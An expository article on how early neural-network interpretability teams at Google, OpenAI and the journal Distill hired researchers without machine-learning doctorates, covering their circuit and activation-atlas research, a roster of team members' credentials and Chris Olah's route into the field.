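# Hiring without machine-learning doctorates in early neural network interpretability teams

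## The teams, the journal and the usual requirement of a doctorate

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally, and how. Engineers build a neural network by connecting many simple units, feeding it examples, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the strength of each connection until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes the program line by line. The trained network may be able to tell a beagle from a basset hound, but what it has learned is stored in millions of unlabelled numbers.

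Between about 2015 and 2021, a few small groups tried to work out what the numbers inside neural networks mean. They worked at Google, at the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, and around an online journal, Distill. Laboratories then usually wanted a doctorate from anyone they hired to do research, but some members of these groups had none in machine learning, the field that builds such networks. Chris Olah, who led much of the work, had no university degree. Many of the members without doctorates had published articles, diagrams, code and interactive tools, which an employer could inspect before an interview. These teams are therefore a small and untidy test of how much an employer can learn from published work instead of a doctorate.

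### Reading one network

Much of the research concerned a single network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, which had set a new best result in the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition contest. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, or neurons, arranged in layers, few enough that a determined group can go through them one at a time.

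Each neuron does a small sum. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number (its weight), adds up the products, and passes on the total if the total is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the earlier outputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The arithmetic is clear, but it is hard to tell what any particular x stands for.

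Feature visualization is one way to see what a chosen part of a neural network detects, by adjusting an input image until that part responds strongly. A researcher typically starts from random noise, and a computer works out which small change to each pixel would make a neuron respond more. After many rounds, a pattern appears. For one family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the pattern is reliably a curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished picture is there to make the neuron fire. They also looked at the photographs that excited each neuron most, where they found curves at the expected angle, and tested the neurons on artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started.

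A circuit is a small group of connected units in a network that carry out an identifiable computation. One of the simplest examples is a car detector about halfway through InceptionV1, which combines wheel and window detectors from earlier layers. Its weights favour wheels at the bottom of the image patch and windows at the top. The circuit for dog heads is more complex. Over three layers, the network keeps separate, mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of the curve detectors by hand, using their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Work of this kind, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's algorithms from its weights and internal activity, is now called mechanistic interpretability.

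Interpreting individual neurons did not always work. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Just after its car detector, the network spreads the car signal across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Many machine-learning researchers also doubted that neurons with a clear meaning were typical.

A person with a laptop and no employer could start doing this research, partly because it needed little computing power by the standards of the field. OpenAI pointed this out in 2020 when it released Microscope, a public collection of neuron visualizations. Drawing every neuron in a network could still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and Microscope spared outsiders that work. Google had already given away the software in Lucid, a free library that *The building blocks of interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced along with notebooks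 that reproduced the paper's pictures at the click of a button.

According to Olah and colleagues, the field also had no consensus on what to study, how to study it, or how to evaluate the results. A doctorate in machine learning was therefore weaker evidence that a candidate knew the right methods, but employers had no agreed standard for judging a candidate's beautiful interactive article either.

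### The groups, 2015 to 2021

Google's visualization work became public in June 2015 with *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post whose strange images became famous as DeepDream. The byline lists Mordvintsev and Tyka as software engineers and Olah as a "Software Engineering Intern", so none of the three had a research title. Olah later spent four years at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and by March 2017 was signing as a research scientist.

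The visualization researchers at Google Brain published much of their work in Distill, a volunteer-run journal of interactive machine-learning articles. Its articles include *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which has seven authors.

Distill's first article, Olah and Carter's *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), is dated September 8, 2016. In the journal's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, the editors explain that they labelled the first issue "Vol 1, Issue 9" so that issue numbers would match the months, which also points to September. Carter and Olah formally launched the journal on March 20, 2017, with a post on Google's research blog, *Distill* (2017). The site already held several articles by then, according to a launch-day post by the start-up investor Y Combinator,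 also titled *Distill*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, dates the founding to 2018, more than a year too late, in both *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (Wiblin, 2021) and its companion interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (Wiblin, 2021).

Someone who joined a laboratory in late 2017 could have shown an employer a Distill article, which would have been impossible if the 2018 date were correct. The first article appeared in September 2016, when both its authors already worked at Google Brain, so it cannot be what got them hired there.

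Olah moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he founded the company's interpretability group, the Clarity team. In March 2020 the team began the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles examining InceptionV1 piece by piece. The first article, *Zoom In*, has six authors, all at OpenAI, and the same six people are listed as the contributors to Microscope a month later. The research began in 2018, when Olah started trying to explain neurons by their weights.

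Olah led the team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, a laboratory that works on large models and their safety. On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which became indefinite, as the editors had said it might.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described Olah as one of the first to attempt a "truly systematic research program" for opening up neural networks. Amodei has himself worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and admits that this colours his account. Still, the dates confirm that a small, overlapping set of people carried the work through two companies and a journal, and then into a third company. This complicates a study of hiring, because the three companies cannot be treated as independent employers that each decided a doctorate was unnecessary.

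### What laboratories normally asked for

In March 2018 Jan Leike was a researcher on the technical safety team at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike said the team would love to hire more people with a "machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". Leike added that a doctorate was "usually the requirement" for a research post.

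Leike gave the Google Brain Residency, a training programme inside the company, as an example of what "or equivalent" could mean, along with people whom industry laboratories hired halfway through a doctorate. He also said that the team really cared about the skills a doctorate stood for, rather than the degree itself. These were having ideas, reading the literature, completing a project and presenting it to others. In his view, online courses and free papers could teach machine learning, but not how to do research. People who tried early on to work as independent safety researchers tended not to succeed.

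Leike's list of signs that a person is suited to research includes the ability to explain new thoughts clearly and concisely to people who do not yet understand them. Public articles are about the most direct evidence of that skill. They show much less about how a person picks a problem or what they do when an experiment fails.

This is one researcher's spoken advice about one safety team, not a written policy. Leike also had a machine-learning doctorate himself. But his team was short of people and had good reason not to turn away strong candidates, which makes his insistence on research training more significant.

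A research scientist was supposed to supply the questions and ideas, while a research engineer built and tested the systems those ideas called for. Leike said the engineering post did not strictly require a doctorate, but a candidate had to be really good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research. *PhD or programming* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presented two people who had taken the engineering route. Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 key papers and reproduced a handful in code, sometimes working for 12 hours at a stretch. OpenAI hired him as a research engineer. Catherine Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience with a master's degree, joined OpenAI as a software engineer and later moved to Google Brain.

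By 2018, it was not very strange for a laboratory to hire an engineer without a doctorate, although Wiblin and Harris concede that Ziegler's path might seem unusual. Ziegler did not rely on published articles. He practised the tasks that the job involved and showed in an interview that he could do them. An interpretability team that hired a programmer to build its tools was following this pattern. It was rarer to let someone without a doctorate choose research questions and take responsibility for the results.

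Research and infrastructure jobs overlapped on the Clarity team. The contribution notes in *Zoom In* list four people under research and four under infrastructure, with two of the six authors under both. A job title is therefore a poor guide to what a member of that team did. The formal requirement of a doctorate has since softened, at least on paper. In a recent *Researcher* posting for its interpretability team, OpenAI asks for "A Ph.D. or research experience".

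### Three grades of credential-light hire

A credential-light hire is a researcher hired without a machine-learning doctorate. The term covers people in very different positions, so a reliable count has to separate three groups: those with no degree, those with a degree but no doctorate, and those with a doctorate in another field.

A physicist with a doctorate has already spent years on a supervised research problem and passed an examination on the result, but may lack training in machine learning. Leike therefore advised such a person only to read up on the subject, find an internship and get a paper published. For someone with only a bachelor's or master's degree, Leike suggested that a master's in machine learning might come first. The interview did not cover people without an undergraduate degree. An employer considering such a candidate must judge both subject knowledge and research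 ability without a university's assessment of either.

An employer who hears only that nobody on a team of six had a machine-learning doctorate can be misled, even if the statement is true, because it covers very different cases. All six might have doctorates in physics, in which case the team shows that research training carries over from one subject to another, which few people would dispute. If all six left school at eighteen, the team shows that people can do this work without a university education, which is much more surprising.

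The middle grade is the broadest. It includes Ziegler and Olsson, as well as a graphic designer with no research experience. Time spent in an unfinished doctorate is worth recording where it is known, because the person may have received some of the training.

One question for an employer is whether public work got people hired. To establish this, there must be evidence that the work came before the job and that someone involved in the hiring relied on it. Many of the good articles by successful researchers came after they were hired. Olah was cautious about public work as a career plan. In the post announcing his move from a personal blog to Distill, he wrote that there were "awesome jobs" for people who became excellent at explaining research, but that trying to get one was a big gamble because the ways into them were "unofficial and invisible from the outside" (Olah, 2017).

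The second question is whether the practice scaled. A laboratory with hundreds of applicants cannot easily read everything each candidate has published and spend an afternoon discussing it, as a team leader with five colleagues can. It may fall back on degrees, or on timed tests like the ones Ziegler prepared for, even if the people running it never earned a doctorate.

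## Who was hired, and what work they did

Nobody has published a list of the Clarity team's staff and their degrees, so a count has to start from the names on its articles. *Zoom In* has six authors from OpenAI: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. The Circuits thread as a whole adds three more: Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. All nine names appear on the *Egan, Ben* page of the ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers.

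Not everyone on the author list was an employee, though. Outsiders could join the Circuits project through Distill's public chat workspace, which had more than 600 members by January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a later article in the thread. Egan and Lim were outside collaborators of this kind. They wrote *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), an article on how to visualize and interpret a network's weights, with six members of the team. The index has nothing else by Egan except the thread itself. Without these two, seven employees remain.

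Author lists also omit employees whose work never appeared in an article and applicants whom the team turned down. The roster below covers only people who joined and published, so it cannot show the success rate of hiring without doctorates.

In the table, "not public" means the fact does not appear in the personal sites, employers' pages or publication indexes used to compile the roster. The person may have stated it elsewhere.

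| Grade | Person | Education | Job before OpenAI | Public work before OpenAI | Work on the Circuits thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | Chris Olah (staff, team leader) | Left university without a degree | Google Brain | Blog, Distill articles | Began the research into weights, built tools, wrote, mentored |
| No degree (probable) | Nick Cammarata (staff) | Won a place at Carnegie Mellon, took a fellowship instead | Start-ups (weak evidence) | Open-source code, a teaching tool | Studied curve detectors and large circuits, designed interfaces, wrote, built tools |
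| Degree, no doctorate | Chelsea Voss (staff) | MIT bachelor's (2015) and master's (2016) | Software engineer at Wave in 2016; later jobs not public | Personal blog | First author of *Visualizing Weights*, edited *Curve Circuits* |
| Doctorate in another field | Gabriel Goh (staff) | Doctorate in optimization, UC Davis (2017) | Doctoral research | Distill article on momentum | Found the first recurring circuit pattern, developed techniques |
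| Unknown | Ludwig Schubert (staff) | Not public | Google Brain | Distill articles | Studied high-low frequency detectors, built computing infrastructure |
| Unknown | Shan Carter (staff) | Not public | Software engineer at Google | Neural network playground, Distill articles | Built tools, helped design interfaces |
| Unknown | Michael Petrov (staff) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Built tools |
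| Unknown | Ben Egan (outside collaborator) | Not public | Does not apply | Does not apply | Co-author of *Visualizing Weights* |
| Unknown | Swee Kiat Lim (outside collaborator) | Not public | Does not apply | Does not apply | Co-author of *Visualizing Weights* |

### How many had no machine-learning doctorate

At least four of the seven employees were credential-light hires: Olah, Cammarata, Voss and Goh. Schubert, Carter and Petrov may have been as well. *Zoom In* had six authors, of whom between three and six were credential-light hires. Someone with no visible doctorate may still have one, since many engineers with doctorates never mention them.

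At least three people (Olah, Cammarata and Voss) and at most six had no doctorate in any subject. An employer may care more about this number than about how many lacked a doctorate in machine learning.

Goh is the only person on the roster with a documented doctorate. Goh's entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians' doctorates, gives the dissertation title as "Optimization with Costly Subgradients" and classifies it under operations research and mathematical programming. Optimization is the mathematics of finding the best values for a set of adjustable numbers. Training a neural network is an optimization problem in which those numbers are millions of weights, so Goh's subject was formally a different field but closely related in practice. A stricter count that treats the degree as a machine-learning doctorate would put the number of credential-light employees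 between three and six.

On a personal site last updated around 2016, Chelsea Voss describes a computer science degree from MIT with a minor in mathematics, then a master's with a concentration in theoretical computer science. The master's thesis was on programming languages for computational biology and involved a laboratory at Harvard Medical School. Voss had therefore done some supervised research, though much less than a doctorate requires. By autumn 2016 Voss was a software engineer at Wave, which handles money transfers to developing countries.

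Cammarata probably has no degree. Newsday's *100K to skip college* (2011) reported that Cammarata, then 18, had won a place on Carnegie Mellon University's computer science course despite his school grades and was turning it down. He had won a Thiel Fellowship, which paid young people $100,000 over two years to work on their own projects instead of studying. *Nick Cammarata*, a profile on the networking site me.sh, says he did attend Carnegie Mellon but mentions no degree. The profile reads like promotional copy and gives no dates, so the newspaper's account from the time deserves more trust. Cammarata could still have earned a degree later.

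Both of the people without degrees had won Thiel Fellowships before they joined OpenAI, Olah a year after Cammarata. More than 400 people applied in Cammarata's year and 24 won, according to the Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces Inaugural Class of 20 Under 20 Thiel Fellows*. The foundation's head, James O'Neill, hoped the winners would show that "you don't need credentials to launch a company", but the fellowship has since become something of a credential itself. This matters to an employer who wants to copy the Clarity team by hiring people with no degree, because both of its examples had already been chosen from a large field of ambitious applicants.

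### Whether public work got them the job

Several of these people had published something before they joined, but that alone does not show that publishing got them hired. Olah has talked at length about his own route. For the other six employees, the sources behind the roster contain no evidence that public work affected the hiring decision, so each belongs at best under "the work came first".

Goh comes closest. In April 2017, while still at UC Davis, Goh was the sole author of *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive Distill article about a standard method for training neural networks. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in whichever direction reduces the error. Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps:

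zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

Here w is the weights, and ∇f(w) is the slope of the error at their current values. The step size α controls how far the weights move, and β controls how much of the previous movement carries over. People usually explain this as a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh agrees that this comparison is not wrong but argues that it leaves important behaviour unexplained. Goh's article lets readers change α and β and watch what happens.

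Goh's article showed skills that would be useful on an interpretability team. It combined real mathematics with an interactive diagram, and it appeared in a journal that Olah and Carter edited, so Olah very likely knew Goh's writing before they became colleagues. But Goh was also finishing a doctorate in a closely related subject the same year, which would have been enough to interest many laboratories. The article may have led to the job, or only to an introduction, or it may have made no difference.

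Schubert and Carter also had long public records by the time they reached OpenAI. The ML Anthology's entry for Ludwig Schubert begins with *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and continues with two more Distill articles in 2018. Olah co-wrote all three. Carter and Schubert both co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah had watched them do this work, so he did not need to infer their ability from the published articles. Managers often bring trusted colleagues to a new company, and doing so is little evidence of whether they can judge a stranger's work.

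Three of the seven employees, Olah, Schubert and Carter, had previously worked together at Google. If Schubert and Carter had no doctorates, Google had already taken any risk involved in hiring them without one.

Cammarata's early public work was even less related to the job. In 2011, about nine years before *Zoom In*, the Thiel Foundation credited him with a decade of programming experience, contributions to several open-source projects, and work for Microsoft, Stanford and Mozilla. He and another fellow were building OPEN, a tool for teachers to make lessons that pupils could watch at home. The me.sh profile lists later start-ups, including one in online education. This record suggests a capable programmer with an interest in explaining things, but none of it concerns neural networks.

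Voss had a blog, but seems to have been drawn into the project by sharing useful knowledge in conversation, which a portfolio does not show. The team borrowed the idea of a "motif", a wiring pattern that recurs in different circuits, from systems biology. In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening article, Olah and colleagues thanked Voss for conversations and references on this subject, which is close to that of Voss's master's thesis. Voss was not yet an author on that article, but within a year was first author of another in the thread.

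### Who did what

The contribution notes at the end of Distill articles are the best guide to who did what, although they are self-reported. Cammarata and colleagues also warn in *Curve Circuits* that contributions are hard to separate between papers in the Circuits project, because much of the curve neuron research happened before they decided to split it into several articles.

Olah did the earliest work and built several tools for it. Goh extended this research and found the first pattern that the team later called a motif, in which a neuron uses negative weights to become more specialized. Cammarata then took over and worked through much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain, and studied curve detectors in detail. Schubert analysed another family of neurons, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of an image patch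 has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons surprised the team at first, since nobody would have guessed that a network would need them.

Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software that made the research possible. Olah wrote most of the text of *Zoom In*, and Cammarata was closely involved in framing and revising it.

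*Curve Circuits* breaks contributions down more finely, into interface design, concepts, writing and infrastructure. Cammarata appears under all four and Olah under three. Cammarata designed many of the interactive figures, worked out most of the details of how the network builds its curve detectors from lines and edges, wrote the text with Olah, and built the software that let readers reproduce the figures. The other authors had narrower roles. Carter helped design figures, Goh contributed techniques and suggestions, Voss edited, and Schubert ran the distributed computing that many experiments depended on.

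The two people without degrees had the broadest jobs on this article and did some of its most demanding research. Olah built the first version of the hand-set curve detectors, and Cammarata expanded it. The authors then compared its responses with those of the real neurons on synthetic curves of various sizes and angles, and found a close match. A vague or mistaken account of the circuit would probably have failed this test, so passing it is better evidence of research ability than a beautiful diagram would be.

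However, it is easy to read too much into who did the conceptual work. Olah led the team and could choose his own projects. Cammarata joined a research programme that already had questions, tools and a mentor, and *Zoom In* credits Olah with research advice and mentorship throughout. A similar hire might get much less done in an organisation where nobody has time to supervise.

### Activation Atlases

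Designers and researchers worked most closely together on the activation atlas, a map of what one layer of InceptionV1 responds to. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, introduced it in Distill in March 2019. Earlier visualizations could show what excited a single neuron or how the network responded to a single photograph, but they didn't give an overview of a whole layer. Networks rarely use neurons in isolation, and Carter and colleagues compared individual neurons to letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader less about English than the words they commonly form.

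To make an atlas, they fed a million photographs through the network. They picked one random spot in each photograph and recorded how strongly every neuron in the layer responded there, which gave a list of perhaps 512 numbers per photograph. They then used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the million lists on a flat surface, with similar ones close together. Finally, they drew a grid over this surface, averaged the lists in each cell, and used feature visualization to make a small picture of each average.

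The pictures needed a slightly unusual formula. If v is the average list for a cell and h is the network's response to the picture so far, a computer adjusts the picture to increase

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The product h · v is large when the same neurons are active in both lists, but it also grows when h gets stronger. Dividing by the lengths ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ reduces the effect of strength alone. The larger n is, the more the result depends on having the right mixture of neurons. The researchers also estimated which of the network's 1,000 categories each cell supported most by calculating how quickly each category's score would rise if the neurons in the cell became more active.

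The finished atlas looks like a landscape. In a middle layer, animal heads at the top left change to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. The other side has patches of text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. Readers can zoom in to see a finer grid.

Some choices behind this map were matters of visual judgement. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms, which would have grouped the recordings more rigorously, but preferred a grid because the clustered pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable" and because a grid made zooming possible. A machine-learning researcher might reasonably object to choosing a method by how its pictures look. Carter and colleagues themselves warned that the layout can be very sensitive to the algorithm's settings, that a badly chosen grid can hide important features, and that atlases of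 two similar networks are hard to compare.

The map nevertheless gave them an idea they could test. Among the pictures associated with great white sharks, they saw one that looked like a baseball. Apparently the network was using one detector for both red stitching and white teeth in a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

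They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each. A patch changed the network's answer to the intended category about two times in five, or about half the time when they could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a square of random noise to make sure that it was not merely covering part of the original object. Patches designed by an optimization algorithm work far more reliably, as they acknowledged. Theirs were interesting because a person had thought of them by looking at the map. However, they tested only one network, and they found no such weakness in many pairs of categories.

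Five people made the atlas. Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Zan Armstrong helped with the interactive diagrams and the writing. Ian Johnson, who was then building data tools for designers at Google, inspired the original idea and advised throughout. Schubert gave technical help and did the numerical analysis of the patches. Olah wrote a substantial part of the text and is credited in the article with "essential technical contributions."

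Before joining Google, Carter made interactive graphics at *The New York Times*. He announced the atlas on Google's research blog in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a post with the same title as the article, and signed it as a software engineer (Carter, 2019). He did most of the experiments himself, though an employer who looked only at his title and background might assume that the researchers did the science and Carter made it presentable.

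He had help with this work and built on earlier research. The atlas depended on feature visualization and on methods from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, both of which had taken a group of researchers years to develop. Someone else did the statistics on the patches. Three reviewers examined the article, and Phillip Isola was acting editor. The authors also thanked Kevin Quealy for substantial editing. Quealy was a journalist, not a scientist; the Brown Institute, a centre for media innovation, describes him as deputy editor of *The Upshot*, a *New York Times* site known for its data graphics. A designer who joins a team with this much support can produce research, but the same designer might not have been able to do so with only one overworked engineer.

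### The argument from combined skills

Olah has a general explanation of why people like Carter, and Olah himself, could be useful. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recommends thinking about the "Pareto frontier of skills". On a chart that plots everyone's skill at machine learning against their skill at drawing, a person is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at both and better at one. The best machine-learning researcher in the world and the best illustrator are both on it, but there is room between them for people who are good at both without being the best at either.

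Olah places himself in that middle region. Many of his early contributions were illustrations of complicated ideas. He says he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may well have been the best person in the world at combining the two. Universities and employers train many people in the standard skills, so competition among them is fierce. Fewer people compete to do work that needs an unusual combination of skills, and that work is less likely to get done without them.

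Twenty skills can be combined into 190 pairs or 1,140 groups of three. Olah acknowledges that most combinations are useless and that a person needs some taste to pick a good one.

If an employer compares candidates on enough skills, almost all of them will stand out for some combination, because hardly anyone is beaten at every skill by the same person. A rare combination, such as juggling and tax law, may have no obvious use, so rarity should count for very little in a hiring decision. The employer has to know that the work needs both skills, and preferably that it needs them in one person. Otherwise it could hire a good researcher and a good illustrator and have them work together.

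Interpretability research seemed to need people who could both design visualizations and run experiments, at least in these years. A researcher who looks at a million lists of numbers has to decide how to display them before knowing what is there, and the display determines what anyone can notice. Carter did both jobs for the atlas. If he had needed to ask someone else for every new picture, he would have tried fewer.

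The argument is weaker as a case against doctorates. Goh had spent years on one mathematical subject and could also make an excellent interactive explanation. Goh's doctorate had not prevented this, and may have made the explanation better. On the team, Goh found the first motif, and *Curve Circuits* calls Goh "instrumental" in discovering many of the techniques for studying circuits closely. Cammarata, who has no documented degree, did the longest and most detailed work with those techniques. Two people are too few to show how much a doctorate is worth, but their work does not support the idea that imagination came only from the self-taught or only from the specialists.

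The team also had gaps in its knowledge. Studying artificial neurons raises problems that neuroscientists had met decades earlier with real ones. Olah and colleagues thanked Brian Wandell, who had pressed them in 2019 not to rely on tuning curves (graphs of how a neuron's response changes as one property of an image varies) and to consider whole families of neurons. They thought this made their work much stronger. They also thanked other neuroscientists for sharing "hard-won lessons" about weaknesses in their methods. Deep training in one subject teaches such lessons, which a clever generalist may not realise exist. The Clarity team got much of this knowledge free from specialists whom other institutions had trained and were still paying.

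A team that hires people with unusual combinations of skills can do without some kinds of expertise if outside experts will read its drafts. Distill's public chat workspace and open articles made it easy for them to do so. A company that keeps its research secret would have to hire those experts.

### Google's visualization group

People from visual journalism also worked on neural networks outside the Clarity team. Google's People + AI Research group, which Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas led, employed data journalists and visualization developers.

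Wattenberg's own career combined several of the same skills. The Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg*, a profile in his own words, mentions a doctorate in mathematics. He then directed research and development at SmartMoney.com, where he made some of the earliest interactive journalism, and ran a visualization laboratory at IBM with Viégas. The two later founded a visualization studio. At Google, he first helped make visualizations for products such as Search and YouTube, then turned to machine learning. On his site, he still describes work spanning "AI, visualization, journalism, and art".

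The two groups overlapped. In 2016 Carter and Daniel Smilkov, a Google engineer, made *A Neural Network Playground*, which lets anyone build a small neural network in a web browser and watch it learn. Wattenberg later commented on a draft of *Zoom In*.

Google's group is a weaker test of hiring without a doctorate than the Clarity team, whose leader had no degree. A mathematician with a doctorate helped lead Google's group and could judge the technical side of a candidate's work. Google also had good reason to know what a visualization specialist could contribute, since people with that background had been improving its products for years. When Carter arrived from a newspaper, the company already employed a former interactive journalist who could explain the value of such a hire to a sceptical colleague.

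## How Chris Olah was hired without a degree

Chris Olah stopped attending university after about a year, and roughly three years later he was an intern at Google. In between, he won a fellowship, found a mentor, wrote long emails to laboratories and turned down a place on a doctoral programme. He described these events in 2021 in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, more than ten years after some of them took place. His blog posts and a few other records from the time confirm parts of the sequence.

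### Leaving university

As a teenager, Olah joined HackLab, a shared technology workshop in Toronto. The city hosted a G20 summit in June 2010, and police raided the home of a HackLab member who had been recording where they put temporary cameras. They found a hobby chemistry and electronics laboratory and decided he was making bombs. Olah was in his first year at university and had more free time than the other members, so he went to the bail hearings and took notes. He took the following year off to attend the whole trial, which ended in an acquittal on all charges.

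Rob Wiblin's introduction to the interview puts Olah's departure in 2009, before the summit had happened. The year off probably began in 2011.

Olah doubts that he helped much. He thinks the most useful thing he did was transcribe a police interrogation and put it on YouTube, where the defence lawyers could click on a line and jump to that moment in the video. Otherwise he mostly had spare time, because there were months with no hearings. He spent it designing 3D printers and then working with a friend on free software for designing objects to print.

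### The Thiel Fellowship

In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship. It provided $100,000 and advice from the Thiel Foundation's network of entrepreneurs, investors and scientists, according to the foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows*. The Canadian magazine Maclean's described Olah in *Two new Thiel Fellows are Canadian* as a 19-year-old from Toronto who wanted to use 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity". He had not yet taken up machine learning, so the fellowship was not evidence that he would be good at it.

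Like a student grant, the money paid for two years of studying whatever he liked, but Olah thinks the approval that came with it mattered more. The adults around him had pushed him hard to stay away from the court case, but they "totally came around once I was given $100,000". He also told people that he could still go back to university after two years, which made the plan sound less drastic. Wiblin suggested that the fellowship served in place of a degree as a sign that he was neither crazy nor irresponsible. Olah partly agreed, and added that an unusual path frightens people who care about you, so it helps if someone else has judged it reasonable.

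Paul Gu's parents took it differently. Newsweek (2017) reported that they were angry and confused when he called them in 2011 to say he wanted to leave Yale for a Thiel Fellowship. They had never heard of Peter Thiel. They also had more to be upset about than Olah's parents, because Gu was halfway through a degree at a famous university, whereas Olah had already left his.

The fellowship also gave Olah an institutional affiliation. In September 2013 he spoke on a panel called "Smart Kids are Doing it for Themselves". The speaker page *Chris Olah* on PIRSA, an archive of recorded talks at the Canadian physics centre Perimeter Institute, lists his affiliation as the Thiel Foundation. Another speaker on the panel is listed with Oxford University.

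### An apprenticeship and some long emails

About a year into the fellowship, Olah switched from 3D printers to machine learning for three reasons. His main collaborator on the printing project had dropped out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had told him over dinner that the project did not seem valuable but was a great way to develop skills, a comment that annoyed Olah at the time but for which he was later grateful. And Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer in Toronto, was working on a textbook about neural networks and running seminars to practise for it.

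Nielsen writes in the acknowledgements of his book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that it grew out of notes for an online study group, and he names seven participants, including Olah. Olah says that for six months or a year Nielsen "basically treated me like one of his grad students", and that this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher.

A good supervisor mostly supplies things that are hard to get from books. Olah divides research skill into technique and taste. Taste is the ability to choose good problems and good ways to attack them, and it is slow to develop alone because a researcher may have to finish a whole project to learn that it was a bad idea. To speed this up, he suggests listing problems that might be important and having a mentor rate each from one to ten. Where the two disagree, they can talk about it or run the experiment. For technique, he recommends programming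 alongside someone who is good at it, since much of what they know is never written down.

Olah then began emailing laboratories to ask if he could visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, put out a call for doctoral students, Olah spent about a week writing one email asking to be considered. Bengio's group accepted him, but he decided not to go. An expert in neural networks had now judged him ready for research training in the field, which the Thiel Foundation had never done. Olah's lack of a doctorate is therefore weak evidence that he could not have got onto a doctoral programme.

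He says a number of emails have been important to him, and each took a week. He considers 99% of the unsolicited emails he now receives terrible. Some ask him to do the sender's homework. Even a polite request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning will probably go unanswered. He advises people to pick a researcher they would be excited to work with, ideally someone a little less famous, read that person's papers properly, and then ask thoughtful questions about them. So few people do this that he thinks it is not very hard to send the best email a researcher gets that week.

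80,000 Hours, the charity that made the interview, reissued this advice in its collection *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025). The advice is now partly out of date, because anyone can have a language model write a courteous email that refers to the right papers. The recipient can't tell from the email alone whether the sender spent a week on it. A short conversation about the papers would be a better check.

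### The first blog post

Olah published *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* on his blog on April 6, 2014. In the post, he thanks Bengio, Nielsen and Dario Amodei, among others. He does not mention a job at Google, so the post is the best surviving sample of what he could do before he was hired.

The post asks what a network does to its data geometrically. A layer of a common type turns an input x into

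tanh(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is a smooth function that squashes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Each of these steps stretches, shifts or bends space without tearing it, as long as W can be inverted (meaning that no two inputs end up in the same place). Mathematicians call such a transformation a homeomorphism.

Olah applied this to a simple puzzle. Category A is a disc of points less than 1/3 from the centre of a plane, and category B is a ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from the centre. The network has to separate them, and its last step can only draw a straight line. If no layer has more than two neurons, the network cannot fully separate them, however many layers it has. If every W can be inverted, the ring still surrounds the disc at the end, so no straight line can divide them. If some W cannot be inverted, that layer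 flattens the plane and lands some points of A on top of points of B. With three neurons in a layer, the network can lift the disc out of the ring into a third dimension, which makes the two easy to separate. Olah trained a two-neuron network, and it classified only about 80% of the points correctly.

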